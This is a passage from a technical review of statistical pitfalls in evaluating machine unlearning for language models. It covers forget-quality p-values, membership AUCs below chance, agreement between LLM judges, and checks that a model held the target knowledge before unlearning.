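The margin is a judgement that the tester should make before seeing the results. A range of 0.45 to 0.55 would include the AUC of 0.52 in which four records in 100 are fully exposed. With no margin, a sensitive test can fail a model that was never trained on the forget set. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes tests that detected a difference between the retrained reference and other models also trained from scratch without the forget set, but with a different batch size or half as many steps. Adding a small margin did not fix this. The paper instead proposes testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained reference than to the original model. However, the null hypothesis of that test is that the unlearning worked, so a tester with too little data would again be likely to report success.

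### Why small forget sets make forget quality look good

Forget quality has the same weakness. *DP2Unlearning* (2025), for example, follows the usual practice of taking any p-value of 0.05 or more to mean good forgetting.

The approximation from *Temper-Then-Tilt* is the first term of the full Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula, which *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) sets out. With n questions and a largest gap of D between the two distributions,

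p = 2(exp(−nD²) − exp(−4nD²) + exp(−9nD²) − …).

For large gaps, only the first term matters. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for D gives the largest gap that still passes, √(3.69/n). That is about 0.30 for TOFU's 40-question forget set, 0.14 for 200 questions and 0.10 for 400. A gap of 0.30 is large. For example, 80 percent of the unlearned model's truth ratios could lie below some value when only 50 percent of the retrained reference's do.

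Results from two papers show how much this matters. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests UUE, which inserts small trainable modules into a model's middle layers. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) tests GUARD-IT, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's activations whenever a question resembles the forget set. Both papers report forget quality on the 40-question and 200-question sets. The gaps in the table are calculated from their p-values using the formula above.

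| Model | 40 questions: p-value | 40 questions: gap | 200 questions: p-value | 200 questions: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, Phi-1.5B (Wang and colleagues) | 0.0030 | 0.40 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.38 |
| The same model after UUE | 0.054 | 0.30 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B with GUARD-IT (Turani and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.0014 | 0.19 |

UUE passed on 40 questions and failed badly on 200, although its gap was slightly smaller on the larger set. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores on 200 questions to a harder task, since the model has to lose more. The gaps suggest that the number of questions explains most of the drop. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, scored ten billion times worse on 200 questions than on 40, with nearly the same gap. GUARD-IT's gap grew slightly, but far less than the drop in its score from 0.77 to 0.0014 suggests. As Turani and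 colleagues point out, forget quality measures how detectable a difference is rather than how large it is.

Lowering the forget-quality threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 weakens the test by making it easier to pass. With 40 questions, a gap of 0.36 would pass. *DP2Unlearning* notes that some fields prefer 0.01 because it reduces false positives, but in forget quality a false positive is a good deletion that the test marks as a failure. *DP2Unlearning* also justifies its threshold by the size of its dataset, 4,000 questions, but forget quality uses only the forget set, which has at most 400 questions in TOFU.

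*CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that adds pictures to the fictitious authors, found that the p-value does not always fall as the difference between the models grows. It proposes measuring the distance between the two distributions instead, which would make forget sets of different sizes easier to compare. A distance estimated from 40 questions would still be noisy, so it would need an interval around it and a margin to judge it by.

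The result can also depend on the choice of measure, and testing with more questions would not fix that. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality changes considerably depending on whether the model is scored on the original wording of the right answer or on a paraphrase. A model could therefore pass with one wording and fail with the other.

### AUCs below 0.5

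An AUC of 0.2 separates two groups as well as an AUC of 0.8, but many evaluations ignore this. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives 0.50 as the value for random guessing in its membership comparison but marks lower AUCs as better. By that rule, a model with an AUC of 0.2 would rank above one with an AUC of 0.5, whose forget set the detector cannot distinguish from unseen data.

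The one-sided test in the Harry Potter audit also discards signals below 0.5. On TruthfulQA, the mean AUC over all 15 hypotheses about the unlearned model was 0.47. The standard error of that mean is about 0.0075, so 0.47 is four standard errors below 0.5, or nearly three with the correction for shared questions from the earlier example. The discriminator apparently could tell the two models apart to some extent, but tended to attribute the answers to the wrong model.

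Pope and colleagues explain in a footnote how this can happen. TruthfulQA invites false answers, and GPT-5 sometimes described the kinds of errors each model made rather than which model was more reliable. Such wording could leave the direction of the difference unclear or even reverse it. Their one-sided test suits their purpose, because they want correct descriptions and a reversed one is wrong. But it makes the near-null result on TruthfulQA weaker evidence that the models behave alike. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which would count any AUC below 0.443 or above 0.557 as significant, would have checked that better.

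### Overshooting chance

Some unlearning methods push membership AUCs well below 0.5. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied 14 unlearning methods to TOFU at three model sizes and measured how firmly the unlearned models still favoured the right answer. Its measure, the margin, is the log-probability of the correct next token minus that of its strongest competitor. In 41 of the 42 cases, the unlearned model's margin stayed above that of the retrained reference, so it still favoured the right answer more strongly than a model that had never seen it.

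Their remedy, *margin calibration*, is a short extra round of training after the unlearning. NPO lowers an answer's probability less strongly once the answer has become improbable. Margin calibration keeps lowering the margin while it is above the reference's, but does not raise it if it falls too far. On the smallest model and the 400-question forget set, the average margin ended about 31 log units below the reference's. The treated models were much harder to retrain on the forgotten answers, which was the aim, but most of them lost a good deal of their general usefulness.

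Yin and colleagues then ran five membership detectors on the same models. Margin calibration lowered the average AUC for 13 of the 14 methods, but this overstates the gain in privacy. Measured by distance from 0.5, the signal weakened for only 6 methods, and its mean hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.32. For the loss detector, the mean AUC over all methods fell from 0.85 to 0.17, which is nearly as far from chance. The models now gave the forget set such low probability that it stood out from ordinary unseen text.

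The results on MUSE's news articles are worse. The unlearned models started at chance, with a mean AUC of 0.50, and margin calibration lowered it to 0.28. Their mean distance from 0.5 rose from 0.028 to 0.228. The main comparison counts a lower AUC as a win, so all 13 of these models are among its 82 wins out of 82. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method often overshoots and suggest that future versions stop before it does.

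### Averages that cancel

The choice of average matters most for RMU, which pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random vector. The table lists RMU's AUCs before and after margin calibration.

| Detector | What it measures | RMU | RMU after margin calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | How badly the model predicts the record | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Min-k | The probability of the record's least likely tokens | 0.47 | 0.32 |
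| Min-k++ | A normalised version of min-k | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Zlib | The loss relative to how well the text compresses | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Gradient norm | How strongly training on the record would push on the weights | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Mean AUC | | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Mean distance from 0.5 | | 0.17 | 0.20 |

After margin calibration, the mean of 0.46 falls inside the range from 0.45 to 0.55, although none of the five detectors does. Four are below the range and one is far above it, and they cancel. To avoid this, Yin and colleagues take each detector's distance from 0.5 first and average afterwards:

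(0.11 + 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.41) / 5 = 0.20.

Taking the average first and the distance afterwards gives only 0.04.

Whether margin calibration helped RMU depends on the measure. The mean AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.46, which means that calibration made RMU worse if lower AUCs are better, but removed most of the signal if the mean should be near 0.5. The per-detector distance from 0.5 supports neither reading, because it was substantial before calibration and grew slightly.

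Averaging over models can hide a signal in the same way. Across the 14 methods after margin calibration, the gradient-norm detector has a mean AUC of 0.51, but its values range from 0.13 to 0.94. Only one lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and their mean distance from 0.5 is 0.20.

A mean distance also has drawbacks. It cannot be negative, so chance variation alone keeps it above zero. With 200 records in each group, a detector with no information would be about 0.023 from 0.5 on average, so a tester should compare the result with that figure rather than with zero. An attacker also needs to know whether a high score indicates that a record was in the training data. For the gradient norm, this differs between methods, so the attacker would first have to test it on records whose membership is known. This makes a reversed signal harder to exploit, but it does not make the forget set indistinguishable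 from unseen data.

### Differences that the score cannot register

Even if every detector had a true AUC of 0.5, the result would apply only to what those detectors measure. Yin and colleagues made one model with CRNPO, a variant of NPO. It easily passed the forget-quality test after margin calibration, with a p-value of 0.79, but four of the five membership detectors had AUCs between 0.16 and 0.18 on the same model. A tester who looked only at truth ratios would have concluded that the model behaved like the retrained reference.

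A score may also be unable to detect a deletion that took place. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retraining from scratch as the unlearning method, so the deletion is complete by construction. One of its plots shows little separation between the original and retrained models in the quantity the evaluator observes. A null result from such an evaluation would not show whether the data had been deleted.

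UNO's membership comparison may have this problem too. Its AUCs were close to 0.5 for all the models it tested, including the original model, which had trained on the forget set. If the loss did not reveal the forget set before unlearning, an AUC near 0.5 afterwards is no evidence that the unlearning removed anything.

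## What agreement between evaluators shows

A tester who gets a null result can check whether a second evaluator gets it too. Pope and colleagues did this by rerunning the Harry Potter audit with two other language models as the discriminator. The discriminators agreed less about the unlearned model than about the other two altered models, and Pope and colleagues took this as a sign that there was almost nothing to detect. That can be a good inference, but it depends on how much the discriminators would agree if there were nothing to detect at all.

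### Four measures of agreement

The audit gives every hypothesis an AUC and every answer a rating, so two discriminators can agree on either. The *rank correlation* of their AUCs measures how similarly they rank the hypotheses by how well each separates the two models. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. The *score correlation* compares their ratings of the same answers under one hypothesis, and Pope and colleagues average it over all the hypotheses.

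The *Jaccard index* measures how much the two discriminators' lists of top hypotheses overlap. It is the number of hypotheses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Each list holds the top 20 percent, which for BOLD is ten hypotheses. If the lists share eight, they contain 12 different hypotheses in total, and the index is 8/12, or 0.67. Two random lists would share about two, for an index of about 0.11.

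*Cohen's kappa* is for labels, such as "leaked" and "did not leak". As Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) define it in *Reliability without Validity*,

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can delete things from their memory, has a typical example. A language-model judge and a person graded the same 100 answers and agreed on 98. Each marked 54 as correct and 46 as incorrect, so pₑ is 0.54² + 0.46² = 0.503, and kappa is 0.96.

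### Why agreement should fall when there is little to find

If the hypotheses' true AUCs hardly vary, the order of the measured ones is mostly the order of their chance errors. Krajcsi (2026), in a paper on psychological measurement called *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard formula:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

This is also the correlation to expect between two measurements of the same hypotheses, provided that their errors are independent.

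With 400 ratings per hypothesis, the error in the unlearned model's AUCs has a standard deviation of about 0.029. If the true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.08, the reliability is 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.00084), or 0.88, and two discriminators should rank the hypotheses in nearly the same order. If the true standard deviation is only 0.02, the reliability drops to 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.00084), or 0.32.

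The main audit used fewer ratings for the other two models. If their true standard deviation were also 0.08, reliability would be about 0.79 for knowledge editing and 0.70 for reasoning distillation. So if the comparison used the same numbers of ratings as the main audit, noise alone would make agreement highest for the unlearned model.

### The three-discriminator comparison

Pope and colleagues used Qwen3 as the main discriminator. They also had two alternatives, GPT-5-nano and a small Gemini model, rate the same answers against the same hypotheses. The table shows how well each agreed with Qwen3.

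| Change to the model | Prompt bank | GPT-5-nano: rank correlation | GPT-5-nano: score correlation | Gemini: rank correlation | Gemini: score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| | BOLD | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
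| | BOLD | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | Persona | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| | BOLD | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The rank correlations run from 0.59 to 0.91 for distillation and editing, and from 0.24 to 0.56 for unlearning. Pope and colleagues call the drop consistent with the unlearning setting being "nearly signal-free". (Their text puts the lowest value at about 0.38, but their table has 0.24.)

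The overall pattern fits that reading, but the results on individual prompt banks don't. If the rank correlation reflected only real differences, it should be near zero on Persona, where no hypothesis about the unlearned model passed, but it is about 0.5 with both alternatives. On BOLD, where about ten hypotheses passed, one alternative has the lowest of the six correlations and the other has the highest.

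The overlap of the top hypotheses is also inconclusive. On BOLD, the lists share three or four of ten hypotheses for unlearning, compared with eight for distillation and editing. On Persona, the overlap is nearly the same for all three, with 12 or 13 of 27 shared for unlearning and 14 or 15 for the others. The reported Jaccard values are identical for both alternatives in all six distillation and editing rows, which would be an unlikely coincidence, so they may contain a copying error.

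### Agreement without a signal

Related errors could help explain the correlation on Persona. All the discriminators rated the same answers. If the original model's sample happened to contain several unusually vague answers, any discriminator that rates answers on concrete detail would give them low ratings, and all the AUCs for that hypothesis would fall. The discriminators may also share tendencies, such as giving high ratings to confident answers.

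The same thing happens in medicine when researchers try two diagnostic tests on the same patients. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, set out formulas for how far the two AUCs then depend on each other. If both true AUCs are 0.5 and the groups are equal in size, the formulas make the correlation between the errors in the AUCs equal to the correlation between the tests' scores. Call this correlation r. If the discriminators also have the same true AUC for each hypothesis, then

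expected rank correlation ≈ reliability + (1 − reliability) · r.

If the true AUCs do not vary, the reliability is zero and the expected rank correlation is r. The score correlations in the table above estimate r. On Persona, they are 0.47 and 0.51 for the unlearned model, and the rank correlations are 0.55 and 0.49. The discriminators therefore agree about as much as they would if they were rating the same answers and there were no real difference to find. If the true AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.02, the rank correlation should have been about 0.66.

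This is better evidence that the null result on Persona contains no signal than the drop Pope and colleagues point to. The same baseline also distinguishes the other two changes from Persona, since all 12 of their rank correlations exceed the matching score correlations, by 0.06 to 0.37.

The baseline is approximate. Some of the score correlation may come from the prompts, which affect both models' answers in the same way and so largely cancel out of the AUC. An *A/A run*, in which the tester compares a model with itself, would measure the baseline better. Because the audit samples answers at random, the original model can produce two sets of answers to the same prompts. The tester would label one set as the unlearned model's and run the whole audit on the pair. Every true AUC would be 0.5, and any agreement between discriminators would come from scoring the same answers and from shared tendencies.

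On Persona, the A/A run would cost about $13 with the main discriminator, at the audit's average price per hypothesis. If it gave a rank correlation of about 0.5, the agreement on Persona would not be evidence of an effect. If it gave 0.2, the discriminators would probably be detecting small real differences that the significance test missed.

### A sensitive discriminator or an artefact

The discriminators disagree most about how many unlearning hypotheses pass. Qwen3 validated ten of the 200 hypotheses (3.33 per prompt bank), GPT-5-nano two (0.67) and Gemini one (0.33). The evidence for the side effects that the audit found on BOLD therefore comes largely from Qwen3.

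Some evidence suggests that Qwen3 is simply more sensitive. On knowledge editing, which clearly had side effects to find, it validated 88 of 200 hypotheses, while GPT-5-nano validated 50 and Gemini 42. Its AUCs were also significantly higher than theirs on all three prompt banks. For the unlearned model on BOLD, Gemini's AUCs were much lower than Qwen3's, but its rank correlation of 0.56 was well above the baseline of 0.39. A less sensitive evaluator would produce this pattern of weaker results in a similar order.

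GPT-5-nano fits this explanation less well, because its rank correlation on BOLD is 0.24, below its baseline of 0.37. With only 50 hypotheses, each correlation has a standard error of at least 0.1, so neither gap is conclusive. Both alternatives also had slightly higher average accuracy than Qwen3 on the unlearned model (53 percent compared with 50 percent), although accuracy depends on the cutoff chosen for the ratings.

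The audit's design limits the possible artefacts. The discriminator is not given the name of the model that wrote an answer, so a preference for long answers, say, can raise the AUC only if the original model's answers are longer. Apart from chance, the main risk is that the models do differ but the hypothesis describes the difference wrongly. To test this, people could rate how well each answer in a sample from BOLD fits the hypothesis, without knowing which model wrote it. An A/A run, in which both sets of answers come from one model, would test whether Qwen3 passes hypotheses too easily. If about ten also passed in that run, the BOLD findings would be no evidence that the models differ.

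Pope and colleagues compared one of their judges with people. This judge decided whether a hypothesis identified a planted persona. Two co-authors labelled 60 hypotheses. Their kappa with each other was 0.55, and their kappas with the judge were 0.67 and 0.53, so the judge was about as good as a second person. This result doesn't carry over to the discriminator, which is a different model with a different task.

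### Low agreement when there is an effect

Low agreement is weak evidence that nothing happened, because reliability depends on how much the true effects vary, not on how large they are. Krajcsi gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They find it harder to name blue ink when the word is "red". This effect appears even in small samples, but measuring the same people twice often gives a low correlation between the two sets of results, because the effect is similar in size for most people.

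An unlearning method could likewise make a model vaguer on every subject by about the same amount. Suppose the true AUCs of the 50 hypotheses on BOLD then averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reliability would be about 0.11, so two discriminators with independent errors would rank the hypotheses in nearly unrelated orders. But the mean AUC would be more than 20 standard errors above 0.5, so this would not be a null result.

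Low agreement between discriminators is evidence of no effect only if their mean AUC is also near 0.5 and they agree above the baseline when there is a known effect. The Persona results meet both conditions reasonably well, since the mean AUC was 0.50 and the same discriminators exceeded the baseline on knowledge editing. The BOLD results do not meet them, so their low correlation of 0.24 is no reason to dismiss the ten findings.

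### Kappa when one label dominates

After successful unlearning, kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly every answer, because nearly every answer gets the same label. Suppose two raters each mark two of the same 100 answers as leaks, but only one of those answers is marked by both. They agree on 98 answers, as the judge and the person did in the agent-memory benchmark. But pₑ is now 0.98² + 0.02², or 0.961, and kappa is 0.49 instead of 0.96. If the raters mark different answers as leaks, they still agree on 96, but kappa is −0.02.

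In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, the ratings on one dimension matched exactly 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Because kappa can be low even when agreement is high, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out and reports raw agreement and two alternatives, including PABAK. With two labels, PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the raw agreement.

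The raters who marked entirely different answers would have a PABAK of 0.92, which is misleading if the purpose was to find leaks. Their low kappa is justified because they did not agree on a single leak. When leaks are rare, it is more useful to report the Jaccard index, which is the number of leaks both raters found out of all those that either found. Here it is 0 out of 4.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* avoided the problem by choosing 100 answers on which the two verdicts were about equally common. Its kappa of 0.96 applies only to a balanced sample. If the judge had marked 5 percent of the answers as incorrect, and each type of verdict had been wrong as often as in this sample, kappa would have been about 0.83.

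Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Norman and colleagues tested 21 language-model judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. A judge with 85 percent agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Some of this gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

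### Judges of unlearning compared with people

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, which studies whether a fact unlearned in one language stays accessible in others. They used a Qwen model to label whether each answer disclosed a fact fully, partly or not at all, and compared its labels with one person's on 192 facts. Kappa was 0.86 for full disclosure but 0.64 for the three-way label.

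The judge's errors also leaned toward missing disclosure. It found at least some disclosure 11.4 percentage points less often than the person did, which made the unlearning look more complete than it was. The gap may be smaller on ordinary answers, because two language-model judges had disagreed on half of the answers in the sample, compared with 8.8 percent of all answers. Kappa alone would not have shown the direction of the errors, which matters most for unlearning.

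Some papers compare only averages. *MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for repeated unlearning in models that handle both images and text, compares GPT-4o's average forget-quality scores with those of two doctoral students. Most pairs are close, such as 0.185 and 0.180, but one is 0.070 and 0.010. Even identical averages would not show that GPT-4o scored individual answers correctly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

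Human raters aren't a perfect standard either. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) used a judge to decide whether a model could still infer a forgotten fact from related ones. The judge's scores correlated strongly with human scores. When the judge scored higher than the human raters, there were often 50 to 100 related facts to consider, and the raters may have missed some ways to infer the answer.

For *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), three people labelled a vision-language model's answers as safe or unsafe. All three agreed on only 63 percent of the items. The paper computed the attack success rate with the borderline items left out, counted as safe, and counted as unsafe. Unlearning reduced the rate by about 36 percentage points each time. The disagreement made little difference because the effect was so large, but the same amount of disagreement could change the conclusion when a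 result is close to null.

### High agreement and shared mistakes

Language-model judges often agree closely. *REDaCT* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for reasoning models, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each sort 100 answers into four categories. They agreed on 94, with a kappa of 0.907. *GRACE* (2026), on choosing which data to use for unlearning, compared three judges on six dimensions. Agreement was strong on five, but on "deviation quality" it was only 0.45 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters.

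High agreement shows that the judges respond to the same things in the answers, but not that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes. Consistency in a single judge doesn't show that it is right either, since a judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their own verdicts when asked again but clearly favoured answers according to the order in which they appeared.

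Different judges share mistakes too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on questions with trusted answers. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five small open-weight models, each prompted in two different ways, served as ten judges. Their ρ was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

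None of these measurements comes from unlearning, but the same problem applies to the Harry Potter audit. Pope and colleagues conclude that their broad findings hold whichever discriminator they use. If the three discriminators' errors are as strongly correlated as their ratings on Persona, roughly 0.49, the three together provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent judges. All three tested descriptions written by GPT-5, so if those descriptions left out a difference, the discriminators would probably all miss it and agree on the null result.

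## Whether the model had the target knowledge or behaviour before unlearning

A score near chance is not evidence of unlearning if the original model would have scored near chance too, no matter how many evaluators agree on the score. The *floor problem* is that nobody can show that a model lost knowledge that it never had, or that the test could not detect beforehand. For example, UNO's membership AUCs were close to 0.5 both before and after unlearning.

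A claim of unlearning therefore requires that the original model score higher than a model that lacks the target knowledge, on the same test with the same scoring. The gap must exceed chance variation and be wide enough for a partial loss to be detectable.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. The original model gets 31 percent right and the unlearned model 27 percent, while guessing would get 25 percent on average. A model that guessed every answer would get 31 or more right about 10 percent of the time, so the tester cannot show that the original model knew anything. The fall of 4 points is also smaller than its standard error of 6.4 points, although it could correspond to a large loss of knowledge. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so k falls from 8 percent to just under 3, a loss of about two-thirds. To detect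 a 4-point fall in accuracy with 80 percent power, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would need about 1,600 questions.

Testing on more questions does not help if 25 percent is the wrong baseline. A model without the knowledge might score 30 percent by picking the most plausible option. The original model, at 31 percent, would then have only one point to lose from unlearning the knowledge, and a real fall to 27 percent would have to come mostly from something else, such as a weaker grasp of the multiple-choice format.

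### A validity-gated audit

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, made this precondition a pass-or-fail rule. They worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 of them in the forget set, and trained a reference model in the same way on the other 900. Before interpreting any unlearning result, they checked that the original model had memorised the forget set, that the scorer could tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the training code worked as intended.

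To pass the memorisation check, the original model must score at least 15 percentage points higher than the retrained reference on the forget set. Their scores on the retain set may differ by at most 3 points, and no forget-set question may have a duplicate in the retain set. With 100 questions, 15 points is roughly three standard errors.

| Model and benchmark | Original model | Retrained reference | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors | Result |
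|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 99% | 81% | 18 | 4.4 | Pass |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 95% | 77% | 18 | 3.8 | Pass |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 99% | 85% | 14 | 3.8 | Fail |
| LLaVA, MLLMU-Bench | 18.9% | 6.2% | 12.7 | 2.8 | Fail |

On MMBench and ScienceQA, which test general and scientific knowledge, the reference models answered 77 to 85 percent of the forget set correctly without training on it. The floor on these benchmarks is therefore around 80 percent, far above guessing. Qwen missed the cut-off on ScienceQA by one point, although its gap was as large in standard errors as that of LLaVA, which passed. Khan and colleagues did not change their rule after seeing the result.

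MLLMU-Bench, which asks about invented people, fails more seriously. The original model had learned something, but it scored only 12.7 points above the reference. With 100 questions, differences between unlearning methods within that range are no larger than the sampling error. The training recipe was part of the cause. When Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA on some of the same profiles for 16 passes at ten times the learning rate, it named the right person 62 percent of the time, while a reference model not trained on those profiles never did.

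MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the answer options in different orders. In a random sample of 1,000 rows, about half of the forget-set questions have a copy in the retain set. As a result, the reference model trains on questions it should never have seen, and many unlearning methods teach the model the same questions they are meant to remove.

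The faulty scorer accepted any answer containing the correct option's letter. This worked well enough when the prompt listed the options, but some evaluations leave them out. Without them, an untrained model scored 87 percent on MMBench, and it still scored 84 percent when Khan and colleagues marked a wrong letter as correct. Under this rule, the 18-point gap between LLaVA and its reference shrank to 4 points on MMBench and disappeared on ScienceQA, so a tester would have concluded that LLaVA had never memorised the questions.

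To check the training code, Khan and colleagues put suspected bugs back in one at a time. As a memorisation check, they measured how much more a model's accuracy rose on the forget set than on unseen questions. The gap was 31 points with the correct code and 2 points when the model trained for only a single pass. It was −4 when the code computed the loss over the whole sequence, including the prompt and the image, instead of over the answer alone. Both faulty runs finished without an error message, so only the memorisation check would have revealed the problem. Two other suspected bugs made no difference.

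After these corrections, Khan and colleagues applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates, producing 234 unlearned models. In 64 of them, accuracy on the retain set fell below 70 percent. Among the other 170, a lower score on the forget set usually meant a closer match to the reference's accuracy, and 132 were closer to that accuracy than the original model was. Among the 64 damaged models, a lower score usually meant a worse match, because their forget-set accuracy had fallen far below the reference's. In their internal activations, however, 159 of the 170 were further from the reference than the original model was. Khan and colleagues caution that this distance also grows with the size of an update, whatever its direction.

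They also found that a model could pass the memorisation check without learning much beyond the exact questions. When they rotated the order of the options, the gap for LLaVA and a similar model, BakLLaVA, fell from 18–21 points to 5–11. Much of what unlearning could remove from these models was therefore memory of particular questions in a particular layout. Training LLaVA on four orders of each question fixed this, giving a gap of 14 points even on an order not used in training. If the claim is about knowledge, a prior-knowledge check should therefore use reworded or rearranged questions.

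### Why models barely learn some benchmarks

In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in MLLMU-Bench and FIUBench, another benchmark of invented people. After fine-tuning on either one, a LLaVA model rarely reproduced the names, jobs and other personal details it was later supposed to forget.

Kwon and colleagues blame too little repetition and the wrong mix of questions. When they trained separate models on between 20 and 200 questions about a single person, recall rose steeply with the number of questions. Most benchmark questions ask about "the person in this image", so the model has to recognise the face before it can recall the fact. Questions that give the name don't require recognising the face. With the total number of questions held constant, models did best on both kinds when 70 percent of the training questions gave the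 name. Kwon and colleagues used these findings to build their own benchmark, ReMem, which has 100 images and 100 questions for each of 20 invented people.

ReMem also has a measure that can pick up knowledge too weak to appear in an answer. It ranks the true value, such as a person's job, among all n values of that kind in the dataset by how probable the model finds each one:

exposure = 100 · (n − rank) / (n − 1).

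The most probable value scores 100 and the least probable 0. A model with no knowledge of these people should average about 50, although Kwon and colleagues treat lower scores as better unlearning. As with the AUC, a score near 0 means that the model has learned to avoid the right answer, so it still has some information about that answer.

### Forget sets that do not match what the model knows

A person who asks for deletion usually cannot see which facts the model has learned, so the request may not match them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in *Confess What You Know*, using 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. For each author, they trained the model on ten facts and then asked it to forget only five. In a second version, the request also included five facts that the model had never seen. They used plain gradient ascent, with no protection for the retain set. The table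 gives the average probability of the right answer.

| Facts | Before unlearning | After requesting five learned facts | After adding five never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retain set | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first version, the facts left out of the request fell to 0.624. Nearly all of that drop was general decay, since the retain set, which concerns other authors, fell almost as far. A tester who looked only at the left-out facts might wrongly conclude that forgetting had spread to everything about the author. Kim and colleagues subtract this decay to isolate what they call the targeted forgetting effect. In the second version, the never-learned facts barely increased the intended forgetting, but they lowered the retain set's probability by another 25 points.

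Kim and colleagues explain this with gradients. A gradient lists how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects the loss on some data. For one small step of gradient ascent on a forget set F, the rise in loss on any other data D is approximately

η · ⟨g_F, g_D⟩,

where η is the step size and the brackets multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. In their experiment, this product with the retain set was far larger for the never-learned facts than for the learned ones. A gradient from a learned fact mostly affects weights specific to that fact, whereas a never-learned fact has no such weights, so the step disturbs the model's general ability to answer questions.

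Gradient size probably matters too. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is 0.005 at p = 0.995 and 0.8 at p = 0.2, so facts the model does not know will dominate the first steps.

Facts the model never learned also make an evaluation less sensitive. If the model had learned only half of the forget set, the average effect of deletion across the set would be about half as large, and a tester would need about four times as many items to detect it.

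As a remedy, Kim and colleagues prompt the model for information about a person, follow up on the details, and build the forget set from only the answers it gives consistently. With gradient ascent, this did less harm to performance on the retain set than two other ways of drawing a forget set from the model's own answers. The method misses knowledge that the model doesn't output when prompted, and it keeps false claims that the model repeats consistently.

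WMDP's forget set and test are mismatched. The benchmark comes with collections of documents to unlearn, and testers often assume that these cover the knowledge behind the questions. *SHRED* (2026) checked this by searching the documents for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one such word for 93 percent of the biology questions but only 46 percent of the cybersecurity questions. Many matches were coincidences. For example, one question is about where to place a safeguard relative to a return address, but the matching document mentions "address" only in connection with network hardware.

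*SHRED* examined five cybersecurity matches and found that one reflected shared knowledge. It concludes that the documents could have taught the model 10 to 15 percent of the answers. One match in five is very weak evidence, and a 95 percent interval would run from under 1 percent of the questions to about a third. Still, the documents clearly leave out much of what the test covers. *SHRED*'s own method lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, but this small drop does not show that the method failed to remove what the documents had taught.

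### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

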